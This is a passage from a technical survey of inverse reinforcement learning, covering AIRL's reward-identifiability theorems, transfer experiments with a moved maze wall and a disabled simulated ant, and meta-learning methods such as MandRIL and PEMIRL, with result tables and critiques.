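The proof compares the two rewards in the training environment. If r' and r produce the same soft-optimal policy, their Q-values can differ only by some function of the state, F(s), and the Bellman equations then give

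r'(s) − r(s) = γE[F(s')] − F(s).

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side cannot either. Fu and colleagues conclude that F must have the same value in every state that the agent can reach in one step from s. If enough states share predecessors, F equals a constant c throughout the environment, so r' equals r plus (γ − 1)c. Gleave and Toyer prove the result only for deterministic dynamics, because with random outcomes the equation constrains only averages of F.

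"Enough" here means that the dynamics are decomposable, which requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some single state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

A simple environment can fail this test. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid, coloured like a chessboard, on which every action moves the agent to an adjacent square. Every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no square leads to both colours, and white squares are never linked to black ones. A state-only reward can then still contain shaping from a potential. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 on white squares and 10 on black, the learned reward is the true reward plus 9 on white and minus 10 on black. An agent that must move at every step alternates between colours, so the discounted extras cancel and its behaviour does not change. If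 the test environment adds a "stay" action, however, a new agent can remain on a white square and receive the extra 9 at every step, for a discounted total of 90. Had "stay" been available during training, a white square would have led both to itself and to its black neighbours, which would have linked the colours and kept any such potential out of the reward.

The condition is hard to check in larger environments. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy it. Gleave and Toyer write that they could not determine whether it holds in standard benchmarks, including the simulated robots of MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for tasks such as Ant and Half-Cheetah.

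Conversely, Theorem 5.2 shows that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. The argument uses an environment with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The agent then returns to S, receiving +1 if it returns from A and −1 if it returns from B. Another reward produces the same optimal behaviour by giving +1 for a and −1 for b at S, and nothing for the return. If a and b swap destinations, b becomes the optimal action under the true reward because it now leads to A. An agent trained on the other reward still chooses a, so it visits B every round and receives a true reward of −1 each time.

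The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. If the expert also cares about its actions, for instance because large motor forces use energy, a state-only reward omits part of the objective. This limitation mattered in the experiments.

A third result connects the theorems to AIRL itself. If the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, the true reward r is state-only, and training reaches the exact optimum, then g equals r up to a constant and h equals the soft value V up to a constant. Kang shows that if h = V + c, then g = r + (1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.9, if the potential h is 10 too high everywhere, the reward g is 1 too high everywhere.

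A constant in the reward is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but it can matter when episodes end early, because a positive constant rewards the agent for every extra step it survives. Gleave and Toyer cite an earlier finding that on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a fixed positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce seemingly competent movement. AIRL's discriminator receives only the steps before an episode ends, so it cannot learn the value of the ending.

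### The training loop

AIRL starts with a set of demonstrations, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train g and h by logistic regression to separate the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Set the reward for each of the policy's steps to log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

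For reward transfer, one then keeps g, discards h and the policy, and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

Fu and colleagues used TRPO for step 4 in the robot tasks, mostly with 10,000 environment steps per update. The policy and the potential h were small two-layer networks, and g was linear in its inputs. They gave the entropy term a weight of 0.1 on the three larger robot tasks, although the derivation assumes a weight of 1.

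A new policy may learn poorly from a reward frozen at the end of training, a problem also found in guided cost learning. As the learner improves, it stops making its early mistakes, so the discriminator's training samples no longer include them. The final reward may then fail to penalise those mistakes, which an untrained policy will make. Fu and colleagues therefore trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one, which they describe as a partial remedy.

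### Rewards in changed environments

The first test used randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. Any action in state 0 earned a reward of 1, and the agent always began in state 1. The researchers stored every function as a table and computed policies by soft value iteration, so the limits of neural networks could not affect the result. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, while AIRL with a state-action reward recovered a shaped version of it. The transition probabilities were random, so actions presumably had more than one possible outcome. The method still worked, although the recovery proof does not cover that case.

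The second test was a maze in which a point moves around a wall to reach a goal. The opening was on the left during training. The researchers then moved the wall so that the opening was on the right, froze each learned reward, and used it to train a new policy.

The third test changed the agent's body instead of its surroundings. AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs, so that its old gait no longer worked, and trained a new policy for the altered body. The table gives mean true returns over five runs, where higher is better. GAN-GCL is the path-level method of Finn, Christiano and colleagues.

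| What was carried over | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, new policy | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state-action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, not retrained | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward was almost as good as the true one. The other learned rewards encouraged the new agent to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked. A plot of the state-only reward showed little shaping.

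On the ant, the state-only AIRL reward was the only one that got the robot moving forwards. Videos on the project's web page show the ant turning around and crawling backwards, using the legs that still work. No demonstration contained this gait, so the new policy cannot have copied it from the expert. But its return was only 41 per cent of what the true reward achieved, so the paper's description of the transferred behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal" is too generous for this task.

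The GAIL figures should be read with caution, because the AIRL policies could learn in the new environment and the GAIL policy could not. Comparing the two AIRL rows is more informative, since they differ in whether g takes the action as an input. The score rises from −41.4 with the action to 130.3 without it, which supports the argument that an action-dependent reward becomes tied to the dynamics of the training environment. The GAN-GCL rows show that a state-only reward doesn't help if the underlying training fails, as GAN-GCL's did even in the original environments.

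Another group, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), repeated both robot tests in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. On the disabled ant, a policy trained on a state-only AIRL reward scored 175.5, against 432.7 for one trained on the true reward. That is 41 per cent, the same percentage as in the original experiment. In the maze, the corresponding scores were −8.07 and −4.98. State-action AIRL did worse on both tasks, scoring 46.1 on the ant and −19.28 in the maze, though its failure on the ant was less complete than in the original experiment.

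Qureshi and colleagues attribute the ant's shortfall to the state-only restriction. The true reward in locomotion tasks includes a penalty for large forces, which a function of the state alone cannot express. Without the penalty, their ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps.

Their own method lets the reward depend on the action but replaces the free potential h with an estimate of *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent in a given state can influence what happens next. It also trains the policy to seek states with high empowerment. The resulting reward scored 348.4 on the disabled ant, or 81 per cent of the score from the true reward, and −7.01 in the maze. An action-dependent reward can therefore transfer across at least some changes of dynamics. This does not contradict Theorem 5.2, which concerns all possible dynamics and a true reward without action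 costs. Because the method changes both the potential and the policy's objective, we cannot tell from the scores alone which change helped.

### Imitation benchmarks and the cost of ignoring actions

Fu and colleagues also tested AIRL purely as an imitation method, with no change of environment. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. The main AIRL entry used a state-action reward, since the reward did not have to transfer. The scores are again means over five runs.

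| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

AIRL with a state-action reward performed about as well as GAIL. AIRL scored higher on Pendulum and Half-Cheetah, GAIL scored higher on Ant, and they were nearly level on Swimmer. Fu and colleagues took this as evidence against the belief, expressed by Ho and Ermon, that learning a reward first is an inefficient way to imitate. The evidence is limited because the test was easy enough that both methods, given 50 demonstrations, came close to the expert on most tasks. The paper also gives no measure of the spread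 between runs.

Qureshi and colleagues got similar results with 20 demonstrations. On Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,826 and GAIL 1,880, against 2,140 for the expert. On Ant, AIRL scored 646 and GAIL 739, so AIRL scored lower than GAIL on that task in both studies.

The state-only version scored lower than the state-action version on all four tasks. The drop was modest on three of them, but on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, the score fell from 1,839.8 to 891.9. A random policy scored −988.4 on that task, so the state-only version closed about two thirds of the gap between the random policy and the expert, while the state-action version closed all of it. Qureshi and colleagues found a much larger drop on Half-Cheetah, from 1,826 to 121, and a drop from 646 to 271 on Ant.

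They again blame the lack of a penalty for large actions. The state-only g may also contribute, because it makes the discriminator's f depend on the current and next states and never directly on the action. The discriminator can then distinguish two similar forces only by their slightly different effects on the robot's position and speed. This would make the expert's choice between them harder to imitate even if the expert's reward did not penalize actions. The benchmark scores do not separate the two causes.

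AIRL users therefore have to decide before training whether g takes the action as an input. Leaving the action out gave the only AIRL reward that worked well after the environment changed, but it halved the score on Half-Cheetah when the environment stayed the same.

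## First attempts to share what is learned between tasks, 2018-2019

Fu and colleagues trained AIRL from scratch on each benchmark task, using 50 demonstrations each time. People can rarely supply that many for every door a robot might have to open, and a flexible reward network overfits when it has only a handful. Suppose an expert crosses a map three times, keeping to dirt tracks. A network that takes an image of the map as input can explain these walks by rewarding dirt or by rewarding the exact squares the expert stepped on, but the second reward is useless on another map.

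Earlier researchers often avoided this problem by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few hand-designed features. That restriction acts as a strong prior, an assumption made in advance about which rewards are plausible. In 2018 two groups tried instead to learn the prior from demonstrations of related tasks.

### Pulling each task's reward towards a common mean

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a separate set of reward weights θ_i to each task i. Earlier multi-task methods were Bayesian and did not scale to complex environments. Gleave and Habryka kept the faster maximum causal entropy method and added one penalty. For each task they maximise

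Σ_j log P(τ_ij) − (λ/2)‖θ_i − θ̄‖²,

where τ_ij is the j-th demonstration of task i, θ̄ is the mean of the current weights across tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This amounts to assuming that the tasks' weights come from a bell curve centred on θ̄, which is narrower when λ is larger.

A choice between two actions shows the effect of the penalty. Let w be the first action's reward minus the second's, and suppose the only demonstration shows the first action. Without the penalty, the likelihood keeps rising as w grows, so no finite w fits best. With the penalty, if the mean gap across tasks is 1 and λ is 0.1, the best fit is where 1 − P(first action) = 0.1(w − 1). There, w is about 2.1 and the probability of the first action is 0.89.

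The test was a 9 × 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold, silver and walls, in which a move went sideways one time in five. Three tasks had the same rewards for dirt, grass and lava. In task A, silver had a positive reward and gold was neutral. Task B reversed the two, and in task A+B both had positive rewards. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks and between 1 and 100 of the third. It had to learn a separate reward for every square, without knowing which squares held the same material.

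The multi-task method found a near-optimal policy after two demonstrations in all five runs, and after one in the best run. The single-task method needed at least 50 even in its best run, and several of its runs still had negative returns after 100. Pooling all the demonstrations as if they came from one task worked for A+B but never gave a positive return on A or B. Using only demonstrations of the other tasks also failed on A and B, so the one or two new demonstrations were necessary.

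However, the setting suited the method because all three tasks used the same map. The lava's location was already known from the other tasks, so only the gold and silver squares needed correcting. When data were scarce, results also depended on λ. They varied widely from run to run when λ was 0.01 or 1, and varied least when it was 0.1.

A common mean is a crude description of how tasks are related. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes instead that the tasks' behaviour is built from a small number of shared components. In its experiments, single-task estimates reversed the direction in which rewards vary outside the states their data covered, while pooling recovered the correct direction. Those environments were also synthetic, and the method's finite-sample guarantees cover only problems small enough to store in tables.

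### A first combination with AIRL

Gleave and Habryka used AIRL for larger problems and unknown dynamics. They expected the penalty to work poorly on a neural network, because a small change in one weight can alter the reward greatly while a large change in another hardly matters. Instead, they used Reptile to look for starting weights from which AIRL could quickly fit any task in the family. Reptile is a meta-learning method that trains on one task for several steps, then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained weights. They called the combination meta-AIRL, a name that other researchers gave to a different method in 2021.

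AIRL trains a policy as well as a reward, but Gleave and Habryka meta-learned only the reward. In one version, they reset the policy to random weights whenever training switched tasks. In the other, they kept a separate policy for each task and reused it when training returned to that task.

They describe their tests as variants of common simulated robotics benchmarks, but report results only for the mountain car, a small control problem. The car sat between two hills, each with a flag on top. Reaching the goal flag gave a reward of 100, and reaching the decoy gave -100. When the goal was always on the same side within a task, ordinary AIRL was near-optimal, so meta-learning could improve little on it.

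In the harder version, each task specified the colour of the goal flag, and the flags switched sides randomly between episodes. Ordinary AIRL could not reliably solve this even with 100 demonstrations. Meta-AIRL also failed, because Reptile can find good starting weights only if AIRL makes progress on the individual tasks.

Gleave and Habryka concluded that AIRL performs well only when the expert has one typical way of behaving, and suggested a link with mode collapse, the loss of variety that can affect GANs. One failed environment is weak evidence for such a general rule. The state included the positions of both flags, so a policy had the information it needed to choose a side. The experiment does not establish whether the failure was caused by the two groups of demonstrations or by some other weakness in training.

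Gleave and Habryka found another problem that matters more for reward transfer. Even when AIRL's own policy did well, a new policy trained on the learned reward failed with most random starting weights. The reward had overfitted to the policy trained alongside it, much as in guided cost learning. They thought that meta-learning the policy and reward together might help, but expected this to require much better meta-reinforcement learning methods.

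### Model-agnostic meta-learning

The other group built on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, had designed for any model that learns by gradient descent. MAML looks for starting weights θ that work well after a small amount of training on a new task. For a task with loss L_i, the inner step uses a few examples to compute

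θ_i′ = θ − α∇L_i(θ).

The outer step measures the adapted weights on fresh data from the same tasks and changes the starting weights:

θ ← θ − β∇_θ Σ_i L_i(θ_i′).

Here α and β are step sizes. The outer gradient is taken with respect to θ, so it has to pass through the inner step.

MAML minimizes the loss after adaptation, so its starting weights can differ from those that are best on average. For example, two tasks might share a single weight θ and have losses ½θ² and ½ · 9(θ − 10)², which are minimized at 0 and 10. Training on both at once gives θ = 9, close to the optimum of the steeper loss. With α = 0.1, one inner step on the first task then moves θ only to 8.1, still far from 0. MAML instead gives θ = 1, from which one step moves θ to 0.9 on the first task and 9.1 on the second. The total loss after adaptation is 4.05, compared with 32.85 when starting from 9.

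For a single weight, each task contributes (1 − αL_i″(θ)) L_i′(θ_i′) to the outer gradient, where the primes on L_i denote derivatives. The factor in brackets requires a second derivative, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. A first-order version of MAML omits the second derivative and would settle at 5 in this example. The loss of accuracy can be much smaller in practice. On a test in which a network saw one image from each of five new classes, Finn and colleagues measured 48.1 per cent accuracy for the first-order version and 48.7 per cent for the full one. Omitting the second derivatives made the network computation about a third faster.

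They also trained a network on sine waves with different heights and phases. Given a few points from one half of a new wave, the network could infer the other half, because its starting weights already reflected the periodic shape. On simulated robots, a policy adapted to a new speed or direction within two or three gradient steps, while ordinary pretraining on all the tasks was sometimes worse than starting from random weights. Researchers still use MAML to learn rewards. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for example, describes a method that adapts a shared reward model to individual users of a language model.

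### Starting weights as a prior over rewards

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied MAML to a reward network. They split each training task's demonstrations into two sets. The loss on either set is the negative log-likelihood of its demonstrations under the maximum entropy model. The inner step fits the reward to the first set,

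φ_i = θ − α∇L_i^train(θ),

and the outer problem chooses starting weights that make the second set likely:

min over θ: Σ_i L_i^test(φ_i).

A reward that only memorises the first set therefore has a high outer loss. Xu and colleagues called the method Meta Reward and Intention Learning, or MandRIL. For a new task, they start from θ and take a few gradient steps on the available demonstrations. Performance kept improving for up to 20 steps, even when the inner loop had used only one step in training.

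Xu and colleagues interpret θ as a prior over rewards, drawing on Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*. The interpretation rests on the fact that a few gradient steps cannot move the weights far from θ. The correspondence is exact for a quadratic loss with curvature k, where one step of size α gives the same answer as minimising the loss plus (λ/2)(φ − θ)², with λ = 1/α − k. In the two-task example, λ is 9 for the gentler loss and 1 for the steeper one. Stopping early thus has the same effect as the penalty used by Gleave and Habryka. For deep networks, Xu and colleagues call this a coarse approximation.

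Like the original maximum entropy method, MandRIL computes the expected state visits with a planner, which needs known dynamics and a finite set of states. The planner must run for the inner step and again for the outer step on every task in the batch. MandRIL is not an adversarial method, since it has no discriminator and no policy that learns by trial and error alongside the reward.

The outer gradient also depends on how the agent's visits to state-action pairs change when the reward changes. Xu and colleagues' formula includes only the effect of each pair's reward on visits to that same pair, although raising one pair's reward also draws the agent away from others.

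Meta-learned IRL needs more than a few demonstrations of the target task. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) notes that it also assumes demonstrations of the training tasks and access to the environments of both the target and training tasks.

### Navigation from images

Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL on a game-like world called SpriteWorld, where a network turned an 80 × 80 colour image into a reward for each of 400 squares. In each task, one object was the goal and two were obstacles. The penalty was 8 for crossing an obstacle, 2 for grass and 1 for dirt. The learner received demonstrations in one arrangement of the objects, and the researchers tested its reward in another, where a reward that fit only the demonstrated route would fail.

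After meta-training on 1,000 tasks, MandRIL did better than the alternatives when it had fewer than ten demonstrations, including on objects it had never seen. A new reward network trained from random weights needed about 20 demonstrations to match it. Two networks that took the demonstration as an extra input overfitted badly. Later methods developed this approach with context variables.

The second test used simulated houses and first-person images in which each pixel had an object label. The agent had to reach a place or object, or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. There were 1,004 training tasks, and each new task came with five demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

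| Method | Carry, known houses | Navigate, known houses | Carry, new houses | Navigate, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, pretrained on all tasks | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, from random weights | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

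Meta-learning helped mainly on carrying tasks, where it raised scores by 8 to 10 percentage points over random starting weights. Ordinary pretraining made results worse. MandRIL's low scores before adaptation show that its starting weights were not a good general-purpose reward and that much of its later performance came from adapting to the five demonstrations. Random starting weights also performed well, partly because the planner evaluated the reward throughout the house, so the network trained on every view in it, about 2,258 images on average.

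Xu and colleagues also report overall success rates for MandRIL of 77.3 per cent in known houses and 82.6 per cent in new ones, but these do not match its separate task scores. With the mix of tasks implied by the other rows, the overall rates would be about 72 and 80 per cent, which would roughly halve MandRIL's overall lead over random starting weights.

### A prior for an unfinished demonstration

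Liu and Zhu's *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses even less data, a single demonstration that is still in progress, such as an investor's trades so far this year. After each new action, the method uses the learned policy to complete the expert's path, compares the result with a path generated entirely by the policy, and then updates the reward and policy once each.

To prevent overfitting, they add meta-regularisation, a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖² that keeps the reward weights near a learned prior θ̄. The penalty has the same form as in Gleave and Habryka's method, but θ̄ is no longer an average. As in MandRIL, the prior must work well after adaptation:

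min over θ̄: E_j[L_j^eval(φ_j)], where φ_j minimises L_j^train(φ) + λ/(2(1 − γ)) ‖φ − θ̄‖².

Each related task supplies one training trajectory and many evaluation trajectories. The tasks share states, actions, starting distribution and dynamics, and differ only in their rewards.

Liu and Zhu prove that after N updates of the prior, with K inner steps each, the average squared gradient of the outer objective is at most

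O(1/√N + log N/√N + 1/K) + C₁.

More computation shrinks the first part, but C₁ is a fixed positive error. The algorithm incurs it by omitting a term of the second derivative, because computing that term would require many extra policy runs at every visited state. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero, let alone the best prior.

The proof assumes that the reward changes smoothly with its weights, with derivatives bounded up to third order, and that λ is large enough to give each inner problem a single minimum. The experiments used ReLU networks, whose kinks violate the smoothness assumption. The theorem also assumes that under any policy, the state frequencies settle quickly to the discounted occupancy. Taken literally, this is very demanding, because the discounted occupancy gives extra weight to early steps and so matches the long-run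 frequencies only if the starting state is already distributed according to them.

The prior improved the learner's performance in the experiments. Simulated robots had to run at an unknown target speed between 1.5 and 2.0, after meta-training on 50 tasks with speeds between 0 and 3. On HalfCheetah, the learner with the prior came close to the expert after 400 of the demonstration's 1,000 steps, compared with more than 900 without it. The final returns were −214.6 with the prior, −386.8 without it and −181.5 for the expert. In a stock-trading simulation built from 2021 prices, the returns were 386.7 with the prior, 256.8 without it and 403.2 for the expert.

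The version without the prior also started from random weights, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the penalty from the benefit of a better starting point. The returns measure the learned policy's performance. Liu and Zhu leave the identifiability of the reward to future work.

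## Inferring the task from one demonstration, 2019 to 2025

Both MandRIL and the meta-AIRL of Gleave and Habryka adapt to a new task by taking gradient steps from shared starting weights, and both need training demonstrations sorted by task. In 2019 two groups tried another form of meta-learning with AIRL. They gave the networks an extra input, called a context variable, that specifies the task, and trained another network to infer its value from a demonstration. If the tasks are trips to different points in a maze, for example, the context variable might encode the coordinates of the destination. To adapt to a new task, the inference network computes a new context, and all the weights stay the same.

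### A reward that takes the task as an input

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning (PEMIRL). The method learns from demonstrations of many related tasks, without labels showing which task a demonstration belongs to or which demonstrations share a task. Yu and colleagues assume that each demonstration τ has a context m, drawn from an unknown distribution p(m), and that the expert is soft-optimal for a reward r(s,a,m). The tasks differ only in this reward. They share states, actions, initial state distribution and dynamics, though the learner does not know the dynamics.

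PEMIRL trains three networks together. The inference network q(m|τ) takes a whole demonstration and outputs a distribution over contexts. The reward f(s,a,m) and the policy π(a|s,m) both take the context as an input. The discriminator is

D(s,a,m) = exp f(s,a,m) / (exp f(s,a,m) + π(a|s,m)).

For any fixed m, this is AIRL's discriminator for a single task, and the policy's reward is again log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a,m) − log π(a|s,m). Yu and colleagues also kept AIRL's separation of reward from shaping,

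f(s,a,s',m) = g(s,m) + γh(s',m) − h(s,m),

so the reward depends on the state and the context but not on the action.

The method aims to learn a reward that, for a newly inferred context, has the same optimal policies as the true reward for that task. The contexts can be arbitrary codes. If q assigns 1 to trips to the left and 2 to trips to the right, swapping the two throughout all three networks changes nothing. Theorists later studied when demonstrations determine the context up to such a relabelling.

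### Why the extra input can go unused

A network can still learn to ignore an input it is given. Suppose half of the experts turn left at a junction and half turn right, and q initially produces contexts unrelated to the direction. A policy that ignores m and turns left half the time then reproduces the pooled demonstrations. The best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every action and context, so neither the policy nor the reward receives a gradient that would tie it to m. The resulting reward is the same for left and right turns, even given a demonstration of a left turn.

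GAIL, an imitation learning method, assumes that all demonstrations come from one expert. Li, Song and Ermon's *InfoGAIL* (2017) points out that nothing in GAIL's objective encourages the policy to separate the behaviour of several experts. InfoGAIL gives the policy a hidden code and adds a term that rewards high mutual information between the code and the resulting behaviour. It imitates the experts' behaviour but does not recover a reward function.

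Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to the reward. The mutual information between contexts and paths is

I(m;τ) = E[log p(m|τ) − log p(m)],

where p(m|τ) is the probability of the context once one has seen the path. With two equally likely tasks, the mutual information is 0 if the agent behaves the same way in both, and log 2, or 0.69, if every path gives the task away.

They set out to maximise this quantity for the paths that the learned reward produces, under two constraints. The paths that the reward produces in each context must match the expert's paths in that context, and q(m|τ) must match the true posterior p(m|τ). Both constraints use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. With p_E for the expert's distribution, p_θ for the one that the reward produces, and both multipliers set to 1, the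 problem is to minimise

−I(m;τ) + E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m))] + E[KL(p_θ(m|τ) ‖ q(m|τ))].

The posterior p_θ(m|τ) is intractable, but its logarithm enters the first term with a minus sign and the last with a plus sign, so it cancels. Apart from a constant, the task is then to maximise

−E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m))] + E[log q(m|τ)].

The first part is maximum entropy IRL within each context, which AIRL approximates. The second is the information term. In the two-task example, this term is at most log 0.5 = −0.69 when paths contain no information about the context, and it rises towards 0 as q learns to recover the context from the path.

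Training q on the information term is ordinary supervised learning. Training the reward on it is harder, because the reward affects the term only by changing which paths are likely. Yu and colleagues derive the gradient

E[log q(m|τ) · (Σ_t ∇f(s_t,a_t,m) − E_τ'[Σ_t ∇f(s'_t,a'_t,m)])],

where τ and τ' are both paths of the policy in context m. Suppose that in some context the policy turns left or right equally often, and that q gives this context a probability of 0.9 after a left turn and 0.1 after a right turn. The logarithms are −0.11 and −2.30. The gradient then pushes the total reward of the left path up with strength 0.55 and that of the right path down by the same amount. A slight association between a context and a direction therefore grows stronger.

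The estimate is unbiased only if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is already optimal for the current reward. In practice, as in AIRL, the policy is not yet optimal. The gradient also includes no comparison with the expert, so on its own it would favour any behaviour that makes the context easy to guess, even an exaggerated swerve that no expert performed. The classification loss therefore has to keep the reward close to the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues gave the information term a weight of 0.1 in all their experiments.

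### One round of training and one new task

Each round of PEMIRL's training has seven steps:

1. Draw two batches of unlabelled demonstrations.
2. Use q to infer a context for each demonstration in the first batch.
3. Run the policy with these contexts, keeping the context fixed for the whole episode.
4. Adjust q to recover each context more reliably from the policy's path.
5. Adjust f to increase the information term, using the gradient above.
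6. Adjust f to separate the policy's steps from the steps in the second batch, where q again supplies the context of each demonstration.
7. Improve the policy with TRPO on the AIRL reward.

Because the distribution p(m) is unknown, the second step uses contexts inferred from real demonstrations, which approximate draws from p(m) once training has succeeded. PEMIRL can do without labels because the network q learns, in the fourth step, from paths that the policy generates. The contexts of these paths are known, since the algorithm chose them.

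Yu and colleagues improved training by initializing q with weights pretrained by imitation, adding a small imitation loss to the policy's objective to speed up its learning, and drawing the discriminator's negative examples from the previous 20 iterations, as Fu and colleagues had done. *Generalize and Guide*, which used PEMIRL as a baseline in 2026, doubled the width of PEMIRL's networks because a single policy has to cover every training task.

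For a new task, q infers a context m̂ from one demonstration. The trained policy can then act immediately with m̂ as its input, unless the environment has changed. In that case, a new policy is trained with TRPO on the reward for m̂, which takes no more demonstrations but many simulation steps. On the two tests with changed dynamics, the new policies needed 5.4 million and 18 million steps, compared with 4 million and 15 million for policies trained on the true reward. Meta-training took another 32 million steps for the maze and 13.8 million for the ant.

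### New goals in a familiar environment

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated control problems. In the point maze, a point moves around a barrier to a goal whose position varies between tasks. In Sweeper, a robot arm sweeps an object to a target position, and in Sawyer Pusher, a robot pushes a mug to a target position. Each of these three problems had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. The fourth problem, the ant, had only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards.

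They compared PEMIRL with three methods. Ordinary AIRL was trained on all the demonstrations without a context. Meta-IL inferred a context and trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations in that context. Meta-InfoGAIL added a discriminator and InfoGAIL's objective to Meta-IL. The table gives average true returns over five runs, with one demonstration per test task and no retraining.

| Method | Point maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer Pusher |
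|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | 968.8 | −50.9 | −23.4 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846.2 | −74.2 | −27.2 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | 871.9 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| Meta-IL | −6.7 | 218.5 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| AIRL, no context | −18.2 | 127.6 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Random policy | −51.4 | −55.7 | −259.7 | −106.9 |

AIRL without a context came last among the trained methods on every problem, because it learned one average reward and policy for tasks with conflicting goals. The three methods with a context did about equally well in the maze and on Sawyer Pusher. PEMIRL had a clear lead only on Sweeper, and Meta-InfoGAIL scored slightly higher on the ant. When the goal was new but the environment was familiar, the context mattered much more than having a reward.

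### Changing the environment after the demonstration

The other experiment repeated Fu and colleagues' two transfer tests with an unknown task. The researchers gave q one demonstration, either of a trip to a new goal in the maze or of the ant walking forwards or backwards, and then moved the barrier or disabled the ant's front legs.

| What the learner used after the change | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
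|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL policy, not retrained | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL policy, not retrained | −29.4 | −51.1 |
| PEMIRL policy, not retrained | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| AIRL reward without context, new policy | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL discriminator as reward, new policy | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| PEMIRL reward, new policy | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The two PEMIRL rows are the most useful comparison because they share the same training and inferred context. The old policy failed in both environments, while a new policy trained on the reward came close to the expert in the maze and got the ant walking in the demonstrated direction. Videos on Yu and colleagues' project page show the Meta-IL policy getting stuck at the wall and the disabled ant turning around to use its two healthy legs. Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator was not useful as a reward, for the same reason as GAIL's.

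On the disabled ant, PEMIRL reached 46 per cent of the expert's return. In two earlier studies, AIRL had reached 41 per cent of the return obtained with the true reward, using demonstrations of a single known task. The setups differ, but adding task inference does not seem to have made transfer worse. Both methods may fall short for the same reason, since PEMIRL's reward, like AIRL's, leaves out the action.

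One reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper and later published its reviews, doubted that the comparison was fair to the policies. The barrier never moved during meta-training, so the policies had no chance to learn to handle other layouts. The reviewer suspected that context-conditioned policies would have done better if the training tasks had also varied the dynamics. This is a reasonable objection to using the table as a general ranking of rewards and policies, but it is less damaging to PEMIRL's main claim, because the demonstration came from the old maze and did not show the barrier's new position. Without retraining, a policy would have had to discover the barrier while moving through the maze.

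Another reviewer thought that the tests required little generalisation. With 100 training goals in a small maze, a new goal is never far from a familiar one, and both of the ant's tasks appeared in training. The reviewer also asked about random dynamics, which make a demonstration less informative about the expert's goal. In their appendix, Yu and colleagues tested a version of the changed maze, which measured 60 by 100 centimetres, with a random error added to each move (standard deviation 1 centimetre). PEMIRL kept its lead, scoring −17.4 to Meta-IL's −30.6, but this much noise seldom hides where an expert is heading.

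### How much the information term matters

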